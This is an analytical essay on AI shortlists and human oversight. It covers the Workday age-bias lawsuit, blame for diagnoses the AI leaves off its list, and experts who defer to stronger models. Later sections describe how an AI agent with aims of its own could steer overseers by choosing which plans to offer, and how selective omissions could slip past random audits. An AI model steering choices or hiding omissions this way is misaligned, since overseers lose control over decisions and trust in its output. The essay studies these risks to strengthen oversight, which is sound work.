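In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday argued that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out. Lin pointed out that Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool rates how well an applicant's skills match a job, with labels such as "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". She wrote that even if the software cannot reject anyone by itself, Mobley's broader theory is that it participates in the decision.

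The court did not find that the software discriminates. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard that Mobley had to meet a "low bar", and the only direct consequence of the decision was that other applicants could receive notice of the lawsuit. *Workday Can't Shrink Collective Action Alleging AI Hiring Bias* (Elletson, 2025) reports that two months later a judge refused to remove some of those applicants from the group.

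According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants against unintended discrimination, as two federal appeals courts had held. *Workday AI Hiring Class Action* says that in March the court let the age claim continue but cut back some of the disability and California claims. *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in June the court allowed claims under California law to go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there.

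By November, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. In two filings on 10 November, Workday asked the court to split up this group and opposed the plaintiffs' further request to represent everyone affected, which it says could mean millions of applicants (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The hearing on both filings is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone or screened out any particular applicant.

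Workday mainly argues that evidence is missing. It says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, nothing shows that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the two sides exchanged do not include it. If both statements are correct, nobody can currently use these data to tell whether the software left out older applicants more often.

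The company also notes that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens the inference that so many rejections must be due to the software. But it is poor evidence that the software had no effect, because people who join such a lawsuit will mostly report rejections from both kinds of employer. A better test would compare outcomes for all applicants at both kinds of employer, including those who were hired.

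### Blame for an answer the doctor could not enter

An expert should not normally take the blame for an outcome that she could not have changed. With a strict shortlist, this principle sorts the doctor's 1,450 errors in the running example fairly neatly:

| Error | Cases | Who could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer was listed and the doctor chose another | 950 | The doctor, though the list may have tempted her |
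| The right answer was missing and she would have known it | 200 | Whoever set the cut-off or made the list strict |
| The right answer was missing and she would not have known it | 300 | Perhaps whoever set the cut-off, since a longer list might have reminded her |

If the hospital, the patient or a court treats all 1,450 mistakes as the doctor's, she becomes a moral crumple zone for 500 of them. The operators in Elish's Three Mile Island example had controls that would have worked if they had understood the situation, but the doctor may know that the patient has lymphoma and still have no way to record it.

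"Whoever set the cut-off" may be several people. The developer builds the classifier and recommends a coverage level. The hospital supplies the 120 past cases, accepts or changes that level, decides whether doctors may leave the list, and is best placed to notice when its patients change. Each can blame the others for an error. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem" in their discussion of AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, and argue that requiring developers to disclose information does not adequately address it. A shortlist is a simpler product, but disclosure has a similar weakness here, because a developer can report the coverage it achieved during calibration without knowing how the shortlist performs after a hospital buys new cameras.

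The law can decide in advance which of these parties is liable. In its 2024 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California discusses an earlier appeals case, which held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two of the main discrimination laws, partly because employers who have to pay will correct their staff. A recruiter who picks from a biased list is therefore unlikely to owe damages under those laws, but the employer and perhaps the software company may. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026.

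Doctors generally do not have this protection, so they may become the liability sinks that Lawton and colleagues describe. Article 14 would not settle who is liable when overseers fail, even once it takes effect, because it describes only what overseers must be able to do.

### Can a coverage target help to trace responsibility?

Defenders of strict lists can reply that they make responsibility easier to trace. When a doctor accepts a bad suggestion from ordinary software, it is hard to say how far the software misled her. With a strict list, anyone who has the list and the correct diagnosis can see whether she could have entered it. If the hospital has also signed a document that sets coverage at 95%, it has accepted in writing that the list will omit the patient's condition in about 500 cases out of 10,000, so it can't easily claim later that the doctor should have caught them.

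This argument is good only if somebody chose the target as a limit on missing answers, rather than taking whatever coverage gave the highest accuracy, and if the clinic keeps the right records. To place an error in the table above, an investigator needs the list the doctor saw and the patient's true condition. To separate the 200 from the 300, the investigator also needs the doctor's diagnosis from before she saw the list. Without that record, neither side can prove its case if the doctor later says she suspected lymphoma and the hospital says she didn't.

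Real records may fall short of this. Robert Williams's complaint alleges that Detroit police never received the other candidates from the search. In the Workday case, the two sides disagree about whether the software scored most of the plaintiffs.

Saved scores can settle some disputes over who is responsible for an error. Suppose a clinic falls into the feedback trap described earlier, and recalibration shortens its lists by raising the score a condition needs from 0.10 to 0.20. If a patient's true condition scored 0.15, the original list would have included it, but the new one does not. The recalibration caused that error, so responsibility lies with whoever approved it without checking the diagnoses independently.

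Other faults can't be traced to individual patients. Suppose a new camera lowers coverage from 95% to 89%, and no one knows how the AI would have scored photographs taken with the old one. The lists now miss 1,100 right answers in 10,000 instead of 500. If the camera only added misses, 600 of the 1,100 patients, or 55%, would otherwise have had the right condition on their list. Many civil courts ask whether a fault more likely than not caused the harm, and each of the 1,100 could argue that it did. If coverage had fallen only to 91%, the extra misses would be 400 of 900, or 44%, and none of the patients could make that argument, even though the hospital had harmed 400 of them. A regulator or an auditor could still hold the hospital responsible for the overall rate, and a hospital that audits a random sample of its lists could at least show that it had checked for missed conditions.

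Lenient lists make the doctor's position worse in one respect. Because she is free to enter the right answer in all 500 cases where it is missing, a patient's lawyer can argue that she should have. But by the earlier estimate based on the mammogram readers, she would find only 90 to 120 of those answers after seeing the list. The override that Article 14 requires could therefore expose her to blame for about 400 errors that she was very unlikely to correct.

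A hospital could prevent this by taking responsibility whenever the list omitted the right answer, whether or not the doctor was free to choose an answer outside it. It might make an exception where she had a specific reason to look further. If a patient told her the patch had not changed for years and she ignored this, she should have to explain why.

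## When the AI knows more than its overseers

In the running example, the AI is right in 85% of cases and the expert in 76%. On some tasks, the best AI models now outperform the people who check them by much more than nine percentage points. If a strict shortlist keeps the same coverage target while the AI improves, the people checking it have less and less to decide.

### How a better AI shortens the list

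At 95% coverage, the expert can correct up to 1,000 of this AI's 1,500 errors in 10,000 cases. If the AI's accuracy rises to 90%, it makes 1,000 errors, and she can correct at most 500 of them because the lists still omit the right answer in 500 cases. At 95% accuracy, the top answer alone meets the coverage target. If the designer chooses the shortest lists that meet it, every list will contain one item, and the expert won't be able to correct any of the remaining 500 errors.

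| Accuracy of the AI's top answer | AI errors | Expert can correct | Out of reach | Share she can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1,500 | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 93% | 700 | 200 | 500 | 29% |
| 95% | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0% |

If the AI's accuracy is a and coverage is c, the expert can correct at most (c − a)/(1 − a) of its errors.

Patients are better off with the one-item lists at the bottom of the table, which lead to 500 errors, than with the original strict list, which leads to 1,450. But a doctor who confirms the only diagnosis she is shown is no longer overseeing the AI, and the results would be the same without her.

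The usual recipe keeps coverage close to 95% however accurate the AI is. If the AI's accuracy rises to 97%, the lists must omit the right answer more often than the AI gets it wrong, which is possible only if some lists are empty. At least 200 of the 10,000 would be. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's exception for empty lists would give the expert back some freedom where the AI is least sure, but none where it is confidently wrong. The software in the running example always lists its top answer, so there she would not get even those 200 cases.

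### Higher targets and longer lists

Designers could raise the coverage target as the AI improves. To let the expert correct up to two thirds of the AI's errors, they would need 98.3% coverage for an AI that is right 95% of the time, and 99.7% for one that is right 99% of the time.

Such a high target takes a lot of data. If lists may omit the right answer only once in 300 cases, a clinic needs at least 299 calibration cases before the method gives any usable limit. Even with 1,000 cases, the standard deviation of the true coverage is 0.18 percentage points, more than half of the permitted miss rate.

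Experts may also be unable to make the recorded answers reliable enough. With 1,000 calibration cases and this target, only two misfits can lie above the limit. Suppose the experts recorded the wrong diagnosis in ten cases and the AI was confident of the right one. Those ten cases have misfits close to 1, which pushes the limit close to 1, and every list fills with implausible conditions.

Physicists have already run into unreliable answer keys. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have failed several problems it had solved. The specialists then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle mistakes, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a Google model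 found a few errors in the official solutions to the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, an exam for gifted school students, and people confirmed them.

A clinic would have to check its own records before it could trust a target above 99%. It could follow the audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which physicists assess the reference solution before they judge the AI's answer. Rechecking only the cases where the AI disagrees with the record would not be enough, because it would miss any mistakes that the AI and the experts share.

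Designers could instead require at least two items on every list. Suppose the AI's first choice is right in 9,500 of 10,000 cases and its second choice is right in 300 of the other 500. The doctor can correct up to 300 errors, but she can also reject the right answer in any of the 9,500 cases. If she corrects 200 errors, she does better than the AI only if she wrongly rejects its first choice in fewer than 200 of the 9,500 cases, or about 2.1%. A hospital might accept a few more errors to keep its doctor involved, but it should know that it is doing so.

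### When choosing from a list beats working alone

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, worked out when this kind of choice helps. In their model, an AI and a person each rank the same options, both with random errors. The AI shows its top few, and the person picks whichever of those she ranked highest. The probability of a ranking with d pairs in the wrong order is proportional to exp(−φd), where a higher φ means more accurate rankings.

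With three options and φ set to 1 for both the AI and the person, each working alone ranks the best option first 66.5% of the time. If the AI drops its lowest-ranked option and the person chooses between the other two, the person picks the best option 69.3% of the time, even though the AI drops that option in 9% of cases. Donahue and her colleagues prove that a shortlist of two always beats either party alone if both are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated.

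The benefit soon disappears as the AI becomes more accurate than the person. If she is still right 66.5% of the time, letting her choose gives worse results than the AI alone once the AI's accuracy passes about 70%. When the AI alone would be right 74.3% of the time, having her choose between its top two options lowers accuracy to 71.4%. If the accuracies are reversed, with the person at 74.3% and the AI at 66.5%, the pair does no worse than she does alone. Her accuracy matters more because she makes the final choice, while the AI can only ensure that the best option is on the list.

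Donahue and colleagues also consider a person who treats the AI's ranking as the truth and adds her own random errors to it. Letting her choose then gives a worse result than taking the AI's first pick, however accurate she is, because she adds only noise. In a plain-language summary with the same title, Donahue (2023) writes that algorithms already outperform people in many settings where organisations use them, so it will probably be extremely hard there for a person and an algorithm together to do better than either alone.

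Critics of strict lists care most about the overseer being able to accept the AI's first choice in most cases and overrule it only when a patient has told her something important. The model leaves this out because the person in it is equally reliable in every case.

### What an override is worth

Defenders of strict lists can argue that losing the power to override matters less as AI improves, because more of the overrides would be mistakes. In medicine, for example, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system was right in 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

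If the AI's errors on the very hard cases were unrelated to the physicians' errors, the AI would be right and the physician wrong in 53% of cases, and the reverse would be true in 6%. A physician who overrode the AI every time she disagreed would discard almost nine right diagnoses for each wrong one she corrected. The real ratio may well be worse, since cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. But a hospital would normally send cases this hard to specialists, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would have happened to patients.

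The physics problems support the same argument, because a specialist who had overruled Astra with her own solution would sometimes have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A better AI's errors may also be harder to notice. Some of the weaker agents' errors would have been obvious to an expert, but Chandra and colleagues describe the mistakes of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems, as subtle. In one case, it used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data the problem specified.

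*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) divides the benefit of AI assistance into the value of the information the AI adds and a penalty for how people misuse it. In some situations, the best policy is to let the AI decide alone. A clinic in that situation should let the AI diagnose, but the clinic should accept responsibility for the diagnoses and audit a random sample of them.

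### Answering what they know and deferring on the rest

This argument depends on overseers being unable to tell when they are right to disagree with the AI. Experiments with AI that outperforms its overseers suggest that overseers often can't tell.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model did better on hard questions than either people or the model alone. The reanalysis suggests that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, so the improvement may not show successful oversight. On factual questions, people did best when they asked the model nothing, and conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter than those that ended in a wrong one. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because harder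 questions also lead to longer conversations.

The strategy can work well for a while. An overseer might know the answers to 30 of 100 questions and accept the model's answers to the other 70. If 75% of those are right, she will get about 82 of the 100 right. She does better than the model without judging whether its reasoning is sound. Her advantage disappears when the model also answers her 30 questions correctly. A strict list could remove it sooner by omitting some of the correct answers she knows.

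In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants gave a first estimate, saw an answer from a model that was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They ended up right 74% of the time, or 73% if the model also suggested what to look up, which is about as accurate as accepting every answer from the model.

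The participants' research also made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. The participants were not experts, and a surgeon would have known better where to look. Still, an overseer who starts from the AI's answer and finds no reason to reject it may take that as confirmation.

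Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested something close to a lenient shortlist. On 122 questions where the model GPT-5-mini had little confidence, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, but could give a different answer. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant.

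Yet people knew some things that the model did not. Across the larger set of questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of the human raters 49.9%. In 8.9% of cases the people were right and the model was wrong, which is more than a quarter of the questions it missed. Xu and colleagues tried to pick out those cases by comparing how confident each side was, but the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and accuracy rose only to 69.3%.

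### Plans have no answer key

All these tests used questions with a known answer. Chandra and colleagues think that physicists still have to choose which problems are worth solving, because in their experience AI agents have poor taste in problems and are slow to change direction when a problem proves too hard. They acknowledge they cannot quantify this. If they are right, people can contribute most to choices that have no fixed set of answers to shortlist.

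Such choices are common in the work that AI agents now do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long texts and code often have no single correct answer, and that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. For example, an agent that has to move a hospital's patient records to a new computer system might offer the hospital's IT manager three plans, and she would have to choose one.

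Measuring coverage requires a right answer for each case, but there may be many good ways to move the records, some better than others. Developers could instead count a list as a success if it contains at least one acceptable plan. Someone would then have to judge the plans in every calibration case, which gets harder as the plans get more sophisticated. The standard is also low, because a list whose best plan is barely acceptable counts as much as one with an excellent plan.

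Here, too, conformal prediction can't use longer lists to make up for a weak AI. Even a useless AI can reach its coverage target for diagnoses by giving very long lists, but if an AI can't devise a good plan for moving the records, even a very long list of its plans won't contain one.

Strict lists also prevent overseers from amending a plan, which is the most natural way to oversee one. The manager may like the second plan but want to keep the old system running for another month. If she can only pick from the three, she has to accept the risk or choose a plan she likes less.

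### Power over the menu

A diagnostic AI leaves out the right answer by mistake, but when an AI agent shortlists plans, somebody may benefit from what it omits. The company that built the agent might prefer plans that use more of its own services, or the agent's training might have given it aims that differ from the hospital's. Donahue's summary lists this kind of conflict between human and algorithm as a question for further research.

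Political economists have studied the same problem with human proposers. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) considers an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. Suppose voters want to spend 100 and the budget falls to 60 if they say no. They will accept anything closer to 100 than 60 is, so an official who wants to spend as much as possible can get 139. The official has more power when rejection would leave voters worse off. If the budget would fall to 20, he can get 179.

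He could also offer 139, 160 and 180. The voters would choose 139, as before, but they would appear to have had three options. If they had to pick one of the three, the fallback would no longer limit what he could offer, and he could propose 200, 220 and 240. A strict shortlist without a "none of these" button puts an overseer in this position. With the button, her power depends on what happens after she presses it. If the move stops for six months, she may accept quite a bad plan.

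Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions. A manager who knows less than her subordinate will often approve whatever he proposes, so he has real authority although she has the formal kind. Their model also shows why she might stop checking. Let e be the chance that the subordinate finds a good project, and s the chance that the project he prefers also suits her. If she relies on him, she gets a project that suits her with probability e × s. If she investigates and succeeds, she gets one for certain. Successful investigation is therefore worth

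1 − e × s

as a share of what a good project is worth to her.

Suppose the subordinate is an AI whose preferred plan suits the overseer 90% of the time. If the AI finds a good plan in 80% of cases, successful investigation is worth 28% of a good plan. Of those 28 percentage points, 20 come from the AI's failure to find a good plan and 8 from the conflict between its preferences and hers. If the AI finds a good plan in 98% of cases, the value of successful investigation drops to about 12%, with 2 points from failure and about 10 from conflict. The overseer then has less reason to investigate, so more control passes to the AI, and most of her remaining reason to check is the conflict in preferences.

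I think the case for worrying less goes wrong here. The tests in physics and medicine show that AI makes fewer errors on questions whose answers everyone would accept, but not whose interests a list of plans serves. And an overseer who has to choose from the list gains little from investigating, because she could not submit a better plan if she found one.

A market simulation gives a rough idea of how much it can help to look beyond an AI's recommendation. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), platforms and sellers learned to exploit AI shopping agents' tendency to favour products in certain positions. When shoppers ignored the agent's recommendation half of the time and picked the best product themselves, the harm fell by 59%. At the more realistic rates of 10% to 20%, it fell by only 9% to 20%. Shoppers restricted to the agent's recommendation would not have had this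 protection. The simulated shoppers always found the best product when they looked, which real shoppers would not.

### Omissions that an audit would miss

The coverage guarantee no longer holds if the AI treats real cases differently from calibration cases. Deception could cause this, but so could a software update or a change in the AI's instructions.

Ordinary audits can miss a change that affects only a few important cases. Suppose a clinic's AI starts leaving the right treatment off its shortlist for 100 more patients out of 10,000, all of whom should get a competitor's treatment. The share of shortlists that include the right treatment falls from 95% to 94%. In a random audit of 500 patients, the clinic should expect about 30 omissions instead of 25. The count often varies by five through chance alone, so the audit probably wouldn't reveal the change.

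The clinic would do better to ask who could gain from an omission and separately check the cases where that omission would matter. If it reviewed 100 patients who needed the competitor's treatment and found that half of their lists lacked it, the problem would be obvious. But someone has to suspect the right group, and when the options are plans, there may be no agreed answer to check against.

### Overseers who lose practice

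Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. Agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and users who keep approving these requests stop paying attention. Programmers who review an agent's work may treat its plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct because it passes automated tests. They connect this to a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are less prepared when they need to step in.

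Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and some of its evidence is users' own accounts. It doesn't establish how quickly an experienced professional would lose her skills, or whether shortlists would make this better or worse.

An overseer can compare three plans much faster than she can read thousands of steps in an agent's log, so a shortlist could leave her with more attention for each decision. But if she never has to produce a plan herself, she may gradually lose the ability to think of one that the list omits. Audits in which overseers sometimes work without a list would give them practice and also provide data for the organisation.

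### More than one proposer

One remedy is to combine the options from several AIs. If two AIs each omit the right diagnosis in 500 of 10,000 cases and their omissions are unrelated, the combined list omits it in only 25. If they learned from similar data and share half of their omissions, the combined list omits it in 250. A second AI from a different developer, trained on different data, would therefore help more than a second copy of the same model, though either would give the doctor a longer list to read.

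Eric Drexler (2023) develops this idea in *The Open Agency Model*, which suggests organising AI more like an institution with separate roles than like a single agent. Some models propose competing plans, others evaluate them, people choose, and other systems carry out limited tasks under supervision. For the hospital, one AI could propose ways to move the records while another, with no stake in the choice, looked for ways each plan might lose data.

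Using separate systems to propose and evaluate plans makes it harder for one system to control the outcome, but the IT manager may still see only a shortlist. If the proposers produce twenty plans and the evaluators send her only three, the evaluators control which plans she can choose from. She should at least be able to look at the other seventeen and ask why the evaluators rejected them.

Competition also works only if the proposers want different things. In the budget example, a second official who wanted his own proposal to win could offer 130. The first could reply with 120, and the offers would move towards the 100 that voters want. If both officials only wanted to spend as much as possible, neither would have a reason to undercut the other. Developers could reward each AI when people choose its plan, but that would also reward plans that merely look good.

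Seeing opposing arguments may help people notice AI errors. The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with 192 participants, half of whom saw the AI's arguments for both possible answers. Seeing both improved accuracy on questions that the AI got wrong, but did not improve accuracy overall.

An overseer could also reach her own view before she sees the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. If people are right 76% of the time on yes-or-no questions and all errors are unrelated, the procedure is right 89% of the time with an AI that is right 85% of the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the procedure is right only 92% of the time, because the person who settles disagreements is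 less accurate than the AI. The procedure stops improving on the AI once the AI's accuracy passes about 91%. The paper also finds that taking more of the AI's advice can work better when the AI is more accurate than people, even if they are poor at telling good advice from bad.

Having the overseer and the AI judge separately would still produce a record of every disagreement, which an organisation could use to look for errors even if it usually followed the AI. The human-first sets described earlier produce such a record for diagnoses. This is harder to do for plans, because an overseer may be unable to devise one as good as the AI's.

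The IT manager can still write down what a good plan must do before she sees the three plans. She might require that doctors can read every record throughout the move and that the hospital can return to the old system within an hour. If none of the plans allows a return, she will notice this without having to design an alternative herself. She then needs the authority and time to ask for more plans or change one of these. Keeping the old system running in the meantime would make it much easier for her to refuse all three.
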